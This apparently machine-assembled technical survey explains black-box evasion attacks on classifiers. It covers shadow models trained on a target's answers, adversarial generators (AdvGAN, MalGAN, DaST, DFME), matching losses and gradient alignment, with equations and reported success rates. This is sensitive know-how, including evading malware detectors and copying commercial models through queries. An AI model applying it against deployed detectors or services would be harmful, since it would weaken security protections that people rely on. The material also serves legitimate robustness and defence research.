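# Black-box adversarial attacks that jointly train a shadow model and a generator

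## Classifiers, adversarial examples and what a black-box attacker can see

In a black-box adversarial attack, the attacker tries to make a machine-learning classifier answer wrongly. The attacker can send it inputs and read its answers but cannot look inside it. In one family of these attacks, the attacker trains one neural network to copy the classifier and a second to alter inputs until the copy gets them wrong. The attacker then sends the altered inputs to the original classifier, which often gets them wrong too. Researchers have tested such attacks on image classifiers and malware detectors, mostly in the laboratory on models they had trained themselves. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies these attacks as "evasion" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

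### From logits to labels

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the input is a vector $x$ of 784 pixel values and there are ten classes. The network first computes one real number per class, the logits $Z(x)$. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

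The softmax probabilities sum to 1, and the predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The notation follows *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016).

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for a correct label $y$ is $-\log F(x)_y$. In the three-class example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. An adversarial attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead, usually to raise the same loss.

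### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that perturbations people can hardly see can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. They perturbed photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled all of the examples displayed in the paper "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples.

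Write the altered input as $x + \delta$. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong answer, $C(x+\delta) \neq y$. A targeted attack is harder and needs one particular wrong answer, $C(x+\delta) = t$. Some authors instead count any change in the classifier's answer as success, whether or not the original answer was right. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, that the two definitions agree as long as the attacker starts from correctly classified inputs, as most experiments do.

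The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, and two ways of measuring size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A limit on the $L_\infty$ norm caps the change to each pixel but lets the attacker change all of them. An $L_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ limit of 2 allows four pixels to go from black to white. An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 rules that out but allows a shift of 0.3 in all 784 pixels of a digit image, which has an $L_2$ length of 8.4.

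Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) used the budget of 0.3 on MNIST for their attack AdvGAN, in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they allowed 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A shift of 0.3 would be obvious in a photograph. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defended a similar budget of 0.25 for MNIST. They argued that nearly all of its pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits easily. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm measures human perception perfectly.

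The norms serve no purpose for malware. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) represents a program by 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. The paper's attack, MalGAN, only adds calls, because removing one could break the program.

### What the gradient gives a white-box attacker

A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$, where $J$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the weights. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as that pixel brightens. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, also computes this gradient efficiently.

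Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned the gradient into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Each pixel moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss, so the step uses the whole $L_\infty$ budget. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label $t$ and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that wrong label.

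Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such a small step to the linear part of the network's behaviour. Suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, that is 9.8. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 0.35. High-dimensional inputs are more vulnerable because the effect grows with the number of pixels while the limit per pixel stays fixed.

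At $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9%. A maxout network, which is stronger, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Much larger random noise does less harm. Szegedy and colleagues added so much of it to digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right.

FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear over the whole step. A large step can fail where the loss is not linear, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*. Its successors, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small steps, recompute the gradient at each and clip the result to the budget.

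### What the black-box attacker has instead

All of this requires the classifier's weights. An attacker who can only reach the classifier through a web interface can evaluate it at any chosen input but cannot run backpropagation through it. The attacker can instead estimate the gradient from differences between the classifier's outputs for nearby inputs, which takes new queries for every input attacked, or compute gradients on a different model and hope that the result also works on the target.

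Adversarial examples made on one model often cause misclassification on another. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls this transferability. Szegedy and colleagues measured it among six MNIST models and found error rates on the receiving model from 2% to 87%. The examples that transferred best mostly came from a heavily regularised linear model, and they were also the most strongly distorted, so the size of the distortion explains part of their success. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest, gives a range from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. An attacker who uses some other classifier therefore cannot count on its adversarial examples fooling the target, but can improve the odds by training a copy on the target's outputs.

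The quality of the attacker's copy depends partly on what the target returns. Soft labels give the attacker the full vector of probabilities, while hard labels give only the top class. If the top class's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the classifier has come close to changing its prediction, but an attacker with hard labels sees no difference. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, chose the hard-label setting because attackers encounter it more often, and accepted that labels carry less information about what the model has learned.

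Many commercial services fall between the two and return scores for only the top few classes. Suya and colleagues consider this the most likely situation for attacks on deployed classifiers, yet they found only one published attack designed for it. When they adapted a strong soft-label attack to use only the top class's probability, it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used no probabilities, so extra information helps only if the attack can exploit it.

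Then there is the matter of data. Suya and colleagues grade the attacker's data by quantity and by how far they overlap with the distribution behind the target's training set, and the assumptions in the literature differ widely:

| Work | Answers used | Data the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Hard labels | A very small set, for example ten images of each digit |
| Hu and Tan | Hard labels (benign or malware) | Own collections of malware and benign programs, and knowledge of the feature type |
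| Xiao and colleagues | Soft labels | Images from the same data sets, disjoint from the target's training images |

Xiao and colleagues describe their attacker as having no prior knowledge of the training data, which is true of the individual images. But an attacker who draws from MNIST to copy a classifier trained on MNIST has the right distribution, classes and image format, which counts as complete overlap on the scale of Suya and colleagues. Hu and Tan tested both a training set shared with the detector and a separate one from the same source, and they expected real cases to fall between the two. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists the need for data that closely resemble the target's as a drawback of attacks that rely on a copy.

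### The shadow model

The shadow model is a classifier that the attacker trains to copy the target, using pairs of inputs and the target's outputs. It should match the target's predictions even when they are wrong, so its accuracy on the true labels hardly matters. If the target classifies a 4 as a 9, a good shadow model does the same. Because the attacker has full access to the shadow model, they can use any white-box technique on it, including those that require gradients.

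This network has no settled name. Papernot and colleagues call it a substitute, Hu and Tan call it a substitute detector, and Xiao and colleagues call it a distilled model. Most work on transfer calls it a surrogate. "Distilled" comes from knowledge distillation, which means training a student network on a teacher's outputs, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) obtains its surrogate this way. *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (2022) uses "student" and "shadow model" for the same networks. *GAMIN* (2019), an attack that reconstructs typical inputs for a class, uses "shadow model" and "surrogate" interchangeably for a network that it trains alternately with a generator. In *SEBA* (2025), an attack on agents that act on images, a "shadow critic" predicts the victim's future reward instead of a class.

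"Shadow model" has another, probably better-known meaning in privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. They trained several shadow models on their own data sets, so they knew which records each had trained on. They then used the shadow models' outputs to train an attack model to tell a classifier's outputs on its training records from those on new records. On retail data, the attack model's median accuracy was 94% for models built with Google's service and 74% for those built with Amazon's. These shadow models imitate how the target responds to its own training data, and nobody uses them to craft altered inputs.

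### The generator and the adversarial network

FGSM and PGD compute a perturbation from scratch for each input. A generator is a network trained once to take an input and return the altered version, or the perturbation to add, in a single pass. This moves computation from the attack to training. AdvGAN's generator $G$ outputs a perturbation, so the adversarial example is $x + G(x)$. MalGAN's generator takes a program's features and some random numbers, which let it produce different adversarial examples for the same program. Once trained, AdvGAN's generator produced 1,000 examples in under a hundredth of a second, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for a method that optimises each image separately.

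The idea of training a generator against a second network comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator turns random noise $z$ into fake data, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two play a game over one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

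The inventors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In the ideal game, the fakes end up distributed exactly like the real data, and the discriminator gives every sample a probability of one half of being real. This outcome isn't guaranteed with real networks because the game is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. In practice, developers update the two networks alternately and try to keep either from becoming much stronger than the other.

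In MalGAN, the shadow model takes the discriminator's place as the network that the generator must fool. AdvGAN keeps a discriminator to make the altered images look real, and adds the shadow model as a third network. Unlike a discriminator, which can be trained without queries because whoever runs the training knows which samples are fake, the shadow model needs a query to the target for each label. It is also trained to agree with the target, whether or not that makes the generator's task harder.

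### The attack as a whole, and where it came from

The attacker first sends ordinary inputs to the target, records the answers and trains the shadow model to reproduce them. The attacker then trains the generator to alter inputs, within the perturbation budget, so that the shadow model misclassifies them. Next, the attacker sends the altered inputs to the target to find where the shadow model was wrong, adds the target's answers to the shadow model's training data and updates it. The attacker alternates between updating the generator and the shadow model until the altered inputs fool the target reliably or the queries run out. After that, the generator can alter new inputs without further queries.

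In 2016, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model using only the labels returned by a remote classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They then used existing gradient methods to craft adversarial examples against the substitute, and the remote classifier misclassified 84% of them. In 2017, MalGAN trained the substitute and a generator together. In 2018, AdvGAN applied joint training to images under the name dynamic distillation.

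From 2020, some attacks no longer required the attacker to have real data. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) trained a substitute only on queries that a generator made from noise. MAZE and DFME, two later methods that *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) builds on, train the generator to find inputs on which the substitute and target disagree. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) gets synthetic images from commercial image generators and trains the substitute on hard labels with a limited number of queries.

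## How the shadow model is fitted to the target's answers

AdvGAN trains its shadow model much as anyone trains a classifier, but with the target's answers in place of the correct labels. Let $b(x)$ be the target's probabilities for an input $x$, and $f(x)$ the shadow model's. Xiao and colleagues look for the shadow model with the lowest average cross-entropy between the two:

$$\arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{H}(f(x), b(x)), \qquad \mathcal{H} = -\sum_i b_i(x) \log f_i(x)$$

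The average runs over the images that the attacker sends to the target. Xiao and colleagues write only the left-hand formula and don't say which of the two outputs is the label. It must be $b$, because with the roles swapped, the loss would be lowest when the shadow model put all its probability on the target's top class, and the shadow model would not learn the target's other probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), from which AdvGAN takes the method, also uses the teacher's probabilities as the label.

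### Matching a full set of probabilities

The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i b_i \log f_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i b_i \log b_i}_{\text{entropy of } b} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i b_i \log \frac{b_i}{f_i}}_{\text{KL divergence from } b \text{ to } f}$$

The entropy measures how evenly the target spreads its probability over the classes. It doesn't depend on $f$, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the shadow model gives exactly the target's probabilities and positive otherwise. Minimising the cross-entropy is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence, so papers that use either one train the shadow model in the same way.

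Training works through the gradient on the shadow model's logits $z$. Since $\log f_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the $b_i$ sum to 1, it comes out very simply:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{H}}{\partial z_i} = f_i - b_i$$

Suppose the target answers $b = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the shadow model gives $f = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The cross-entropy is $0.7 \times 0.693 + 0.2 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 1.609 = 0.887$. Of this, 0.802 is the entropy of the target's answer, and the remaining 0.085 is the KL divergence. The gradient with respect to the logits is $(-0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$, so gradient descent raises the first logit and lowers the other two. The gradient shrinks as the shadow model's probabilities approach the target's, and it is zero when they are equal.

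### What a hard label leaves out

If the target returns only its top class, the attacker has to train on the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ instead:

| Answer | Vector used as the label | Loss | Part that training can remove | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.887 | 0.085 | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Hard label | (1, 0, 0) | 0.693 | 0.693 | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |

The loss is lower with the hard label only because a hard label has no entropy. The gradient is larger, and it is not zero even when the shadow model matches the target exactly. At $f = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the gradient is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, which pushes the shadow model to be more confident than the target.

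The hard label also hides the probabilities that the target assigns to the wrong classes. The entries 0.3 and 0.2 in the last column of the table are the shadow model's own probabilities. The target gives the second class twice the probability of the third, which would help an attacker choose a wrong class to aim for, but the hard-label gradient doesn't reflect this. The attacker can recover some of this information only by sending many similar images and seeing where the label changes.

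Hinton and colleagues use a photograph of a BMW to show why the small probabilities a classifier gives to wrong classes are useful. A good classifier is very unlikely to mistake the BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) calls this kind of information "dark knowledge". Soft labels include it, so they carry more information per query than hard labels. Hinton and colleagues add that soft labels make the gradient vary less between training cases, so the student can often learn from much less data.

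"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of soft labels on MNIST. A small network trained on the correct labels made 146 errors on the 10,000 test digits. When it was also trained to match the soft labels of a larger network, which made 67 errors, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the small network's bias against answering "3", which took a change to one parameter, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set without having seen a 3 in training. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the larger network gave to "3" on images of other digits. An attacker with soft labels can fill gaps in a data set in the same way. With hard labels, the only images labelled "3" would have been those that the larger network misclassified.

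When a target is very confident, the differences between its smallest probabilities are informative, but those probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect the cross-entropy. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network shown a handwritten 2 gives the class "3" a probability of $10^{-6}$ and "7" only $10^{-9}$. They divide all the logits in both networks by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. An attacker who sees only the target's probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. At $T = 20$, "3" gets about half the probability of "2", and "7" gets about a third of it.

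Zhou and colleagues tested their data-free attack, DaST, with both soft and hard labels. They used the trained shadow models to craft adversarial examples with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. On MNIST, 96.4% of the examples fooled the target when the shadow model had learned from soft labels, and 64.6% when it had learned from hard labels. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 59.7% and 28.4%. Hard labels did better against a tutorial model hosted on Microsoft Azure, where 98.4% of the examples succeeded, compared with 96.4% for soft labels. In targeted attacks on that model, the rates were 71.2% for hard labels and 50.2% for soft labels. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a very simple target, which classified only 91.9% of MNIST digits correctly.

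DaST uses cross-entropy for hard labels and the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities for soft labels, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the labels from that of the loss. Success against the Azure model also levelled off at different points, after about 20 million queries with hard labels and 2 million with soft labels. The gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are still large enough to suggest that soft labels usually help.

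### Agreement away from the training inputs

The loss measures agreement only on the inputs in the attacker's data. Xiao and colleagues note that after they train their shadow model on ordinary images, it is unclear how closely it matches the target on adversarial examples, which were not in its training data. AdvGAN therefore also queries the target with the generator's outputs.

*Contract And Conquer* attacks one image at a time, so its surrogate only needs to be accurate in a small region. It trains the surrogate by cross-entropy on that image and the 299 images closest to it among 10,000 drawn at random. Whenever an adversarial example fails on the target, the method adds it to the training set with the target's answer and narrows its search. The proof that the attack eventually succeeds relies on this narrowing and on assumptions about the surrogate, including that it predicts the target's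 class, by some margin, on the points already queried. A generator has to work for every image it receives, so its shadow model needs to be accurate over a much wider region.

In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) give an example of how quickly agreement between models can fade as perturbations grow. They distilled two large networks into a small student and used its adversarial examples to attack a third network, GoogLeNet. For one photograph of a cat, they mapped the perturbations that left each model's answer unchanged. Close to the photograph, the student's boundary nearly coincided with GoogLeNet's. With perturbations about eight times larger, the student recognised the cat only in a small, almost circular region, while its two teachers still recognised it over wide, irregular areas. The comparison covers only one image, and the student had learned from models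 other than the one under attack.

A shadow model's accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor guide to how often its adversarial examples fool the target. On CIFAR-10, DaST's soft-label shadow model classified only 25.2% of the test images correctly, but almost 60% of the BIM examples made with it fooled the target. BIM examples made with a ResNet-50 trained on the target's own training set did no better, at 59.2%.

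### Agreement of input gradients

The generator learns by backpropagation through the shadow model, using the gradient of the shadow model's loss with respect to the altered image. The attack works only if changes that raise the shadow model's loss also raise the target's. Cross-entropy compares the two models' outputs but does not directly constrain how those outputs change with the image.

A shadow model can match the target's answers on all of the attacker's data and still have very different slopes. Suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness $x$, the target's logit for some class is $x$, and the shadow model's is $x + 0.1 \sin(100 \pi x)$. The logits agree exactly at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and never differ by more than 0.1. If the attacker's data consist of those points, the fit is perfect. But the target's slope is 1 everywhere, while the shadow model's alternates between about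 32 and −30 from one point to the next. At half of the points, an attacker following the shadow model's slope would move the pixel in the wrong direction. Real networks are seldom this jagged, but a low matching loss does not rule it out.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what a misaligned gradient costs. Let $g_f$ and $g_b$ be the input gradients of the shadow model's and the target's losses. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ takes a step of that length along $g_f$. If the target's loss is roughly linear over the step, it rises by

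$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon \, \frac{g_f^\top g_b}{\|g_f\|_2} = \epsilon \, \|g_b\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. A white-box attacker would step along $g_b$ itself and gain $\epsilon \|g_b\|_2$. The cosine is thus the share of the white-box gain that survives the use of a copy: all of it at 0°, half at 60° and none at 90°. Even a low cosine can be valuable. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, so 0.2 is already far better than chance.

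Under the $L_\infty$ limits that AdvGAN uses, only the sign of each pixel's gradient matters for such a step, and the share becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{f,i}) \, g_{b,i}}{\sum_i |g_{b,i}|}$$

If the signs agree on pixels that make up 60% of the target's total gradient and disagree on the other 40%, the attacker keeps 20% of the white-box gain.

Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with models from linear classifiers to neural networks. Surrogates whose gradients were better aligned with the target's produced more successful attacks. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also found that greater gradient similarity clearly correlated with lower target accuracy on the transferred examples ($p < 0.001$ for all the pairs of models evaluated). However, alignment did not fully explain how well the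 examples transferred. In many cases they began to transfer less well as the surrogate's training went on, although the gradients stayed about as similar.

Other work suggests that a surrogate's smoothness also affects how well attacks transfer. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, less complex surrogates usually did better because their loss has fewer local maxima where an attack can get stuck. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compared surrogates on CIFAR-10 and found that the best were always trained with methods that make a network smoother. These even beat surrogates trained the same way as the target.

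Training on soft labels may also make a shadow model a better basis for attacks by smoothing its loss surface, apart from how well the model copies the target. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) adjusts a surrogate to agree with another model. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the adjusted surrogate had smaller input gradients than before, especially at adversarial examples, and its loss surface around them was flatter. The paper connects these results with earlier findings that training on soft labels smooths the loss surface.

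Gradient alignment also depends on the input at which it is measured. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) examined an attack that takes many small steps on a substitute model. The substitute's gradients were often poorly aligned with the victim's, and the alignment could get worse after the first few steps. A generator trained for a long time against a fixed shadow model is likely to have the same problem, because it also moves inputs into regions that only the shadow model distinguishes.

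Gradient similarity also depends on the kind of target. *RobustBlack* (2024) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of many pairs of models on 1,000 ImageNet images. Targets hardened against adversarial examples had gradients more like those of other hardened models than those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. An ordinary network may therefore be a poor stand-in for a hardened target. It is unclear whether this still holds once the network has been trained on the target's answers, since these studies mostly used surrogates that had never learned from the target. Xiao and colleagues report attack success rates for AdvGAN but don't compare gradients, so the evidence that its shadow model's gradients resemble the target's is indirect.

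### Other matching losses

Cross-entropy is not the only choice. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Few pixels attacks with generative model*, combine the true label $y$ with the squared difference between the two models' logits. With $\hat{M}$ for the shadow model and $M$ for the target, they write the loss as

$$L_{im} = y \log \hat{M}(x) + (\hat{M}(x) - M(x))^2$$

The first term needs a minus sign to work as a loss, which the printed formula presumably omits by mistake. The term is meant to give the shadow model basic knowledge of the data, but it requires correctly labelled images and works against copying the target wherever the target is wrong. If the target mistakes a 4 for a 9, the squared error pulls the shadow model towards "9" while the true label pulls it towards "4".

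Hinton and colleagues found that giving the true labels a small weight helps a student that is too small to match its teacher exactly, because it then errs in the direction of the correct answer. But they wanted the student to be accurate, whereas an attacker wants it to match the teacher. Pradhan and colleagues tested the effect on attacks and concluded that true labels improve transfer, but at a temperature of 1, adding them raised the success rates in only one of four settings and left them unchanged or slightly lower in the other three. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 had a much more consistent effect, reducing success in all 24 comparisons. A high temperature, which helped Hinton's student classify digits, seems to have made these students worse at producing adversarial examples.

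Li and colleagues compared a trained shadow model with a randomly initialised one, using an attack that changes 15 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. With the trained shadow model, the attack reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 target from 82.7% to about 66.6%, a relative drop of 19.45%. With the untrained one, the relative drop was 4.03%. The shadow model evidently guides the generator, though the attack as a whole was fairly weak. The study did not test the two terms of the loss separately.

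The most informative comparison of losses comes from Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*. Their method, DFME, trains a copy on images that a generator invents, and they tried three ways of measuring the mismatch. The targets were a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 95.5% and a classifier for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 96.2%. The figures give the accuracy of the copies:

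| Matching loss | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ distance between logits, with the target's recovered from its probabilities | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| KL divergence | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| $L_1$ distance, with plain log-probabilities in place of the target's logits | 73.2% | 94.4% |

The $L_1$ distance adds up the absolute differences, $\sum_i |v_i - z_i|$, where $v$ stands for the target's logits. The attacker does not see these but can nearly reconstruct them. Taking the logarithm of a softmax probability gives

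$$\log b_i = v_i - \log \sum_j e^{v_j}$$

so each log-probability is the logit plus an offset. The offset is the same for every class but differs from image to image. Subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities removes it and leaves $v_i$ minus the mean logit. For $b = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the log-probabilities are $(-0.357, -1.609, -2.303)$ with a mean of $-1.423$, and the recovered logits are $(1.066, -0.187, -0.880)$. Putting these through a softmax returns the original probabilities.

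The attacker cannot recover the mean of the true logits, but in practice it is almost zero. For three architectures, Truong and colleagues measured an average error of at most 0.00002 in the recovered logits, compared with 4 to 5 for plain log-probabilities. If the attacker trains on uncorrected log-probabilities, the shadow model must also reproduce an offset for each image that has no bearing on the classes. This lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one on SVHN. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because the softmax cancels any offset. Recovering the logits requires a probability for every class, so a service can prevent it by hiding or rounding the probabilities.

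### Why the objection to KL divergence may not apply to AdvGAN

Truong and colleagues attribute the KL divergence's poor result to vanishing gradients. DFME's generator is trained to produce images on which the copy and the target disagree, so it maximises the same loss that the copy minimises, and its training needs that loss's gradient with respect to the image. When the copy closely matches the target, this gradient is roughly a sum over classes of the difference between the two models' logit gradients, multiplied by the relative error in that class's probability. As the copy improves, these errors shrink towards zero, and so does the gradient. With the $L_1$ distance, the multiplier is always 1 or −1, so it doesn't shrink as the copy improves.

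They present this as a hypothesis and say that they cannot prove it without further assumptions. In their measurements, the KL gradient shrank markedly as the copy improved and the $L_1$ gradient shrank more slowly, which fits the hypothesis. The advantage of the $L_1$ distance depends on the copy's input gradients still differing from the target's when their outputs agree. If the input gradients matched too, their differences would be zero and the $L_1$ gradient would also vanish.

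For a targeted attack, AdvGAN's generator minimises a margin on the shadow model alone, $\max(\max_{i \neq t} f_i - f_t, \, 0)$, where $t$ is the chosen wrong class and $f$ is evaluated on the altered image. It never maximises the matching loss, as DFME's generator does. Suppose the shadow model is a perfect copy and both models output $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. The gradient of the matching loss is then zero, so DFME's generator would learn nothing from this image. If $t$ is the second class, AdvGAN's margin is $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$, which still gives its generator a gradient. This gradient becomes more useful as the shadow model gets closer to the target.

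Truong and colleagues also trained copies with the KL divergence on ordinary images instead of generated ones, using at most 50,000 distinct images. With CIFAR-10 images, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 95.2% accuracy, close to the target's 95.5%. So the KL divergence, and with it cross-entropy, can fit a copy very well when no generator is trained with it. In DFME's comparison of losses, each change of loss affected both the copy and the generator, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

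### Choosing the shadow model's architecture and data

The attacker does not know the target's architecture and has to guess one. Truong and colleagues consider it enough to choose a network with sufficient capacity and of a type suited to the task, such as a convolutional network for images. They copied a 34-layer network with an 18-layer one. Li and colleagues used only three convolutional layers. A black-box attacker cannot use methods that also match a teacher's hidden layers, a step that *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* describes as additional supervision.

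The shadow model's architecture can make a large difference to the attack. Against a VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10, DaST's untargeted BIM examples succeeded 93.1% of the time with VGG-13 as the shadow model, 59.7% with ResNet-50 and 31.7% with ResNet-18. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to VGG-13 being the simpler model, but its architecture is also closer to the target's. With the single-step FGSM, however, VGG-13 did worst, at 6.9%, compared with 18.0% for ResNet-18 and 39.6% for ResNet-50. On MNIST, the largest of three shadow models did best in most attacks. Also on MNIST, when Xiao and colleagues trained their shadow model only once, on ordinary images, the attack worked best against the target with the same architecture. These results don't give a simple rule about size, but resemblance to the target probably helps.

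Truong and colleagues also varied the images sent to the target, again with the KL divergence. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting copies:

| Images sent to the target | Copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier | Copy of the SVHN classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

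CIFAR-100 images worked almost as well. Their classes differ from CIFAR-10's, but both data sets come from the same larger collection of photographs. House numbers worked poorly, and with random noise the copy did no better than guessing among ten classes. The SVHN classifier was far easier to copy. The copy reached 84.1% accuracy with noise alone and 96.1% with images from only five of the ten classes, almost the same as with all ten. Truong and colleagues conclude that similar data matter most when the task is complex. AdvGAN's attacker had images from the same data set as the target's, so its CIFAR-10 results come from the most favourable case and don't show how well it would do with worse data.

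## How the generator learns to fool the shadow model

Once the attacker has a shadow model, they can train a generator against it without querying the target again. For an image $x$, AdvGAN's generator $G$ outputs the perturbation $G(x)$. Xiao and colleagues adapted the generator's design from networks that translate one kind of image into another.

### One training step on images

A training step starts with a batch of 128 images. The generator computes a perturbation for each, and the altered images $x' = x + G(x)$ go to two networks. The discriminator $D$ estimates whether each one is an unaltered image, and the shadow model $f$ classifies it. A single loss $L$ combines the outputs of both networks with the size of the perturbation. Backpropagation then carries the gradient of this loss back to the altered pixels, and from there to the generator's weights $\theta_G$:

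$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G} = \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p} \, \frac{\partial G(x)_p}{\partial \theta_G}$$

The sum runs over the pixels $p$. The first factor gives the direction each pixel should move, much like the gradient in FGSM. FGSM uses that gradient to change one image, while AdvGAN uses it to update the generator's weights, which are shared across all images, so the generator has to learn a rule that works for most of them. The shadow model's weights stay fixed during this step, while the discriminator trains alongside the generator.

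An attacker who has the target's weights can replace the shadow model with the target and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the weights only while training the generator. They used this setting to compare loss functions and to test how realistic the images look, so neither result involves a shadow model.

### The three losses

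The misclassification loss for a chosen wrong class $t$ is the margin introduced in the last section, which comes from Carlini and Wagner. In full, it includes a constant $\kappa$ that AdvGAN sets to zero:

$$L_{adv} = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f(x')_i - f(x')_t,\; \kappa\right), \qquad \kappa = 0$$

Suppose the image is a 4, the chosen class is 9, and the shadow model gives the altered image a probability of 0.6 for "4" and 0.3 for "9". The loss is the difference, 0.3. A few updates later the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, so the difference is −0.1 and the loss is zero. Once "9" is more probable than "4", the image affects the generator only through the other two losses. With these probabilities, cross-entropy would still be 0.69, and minimizing it would keep raising the probability of "9".

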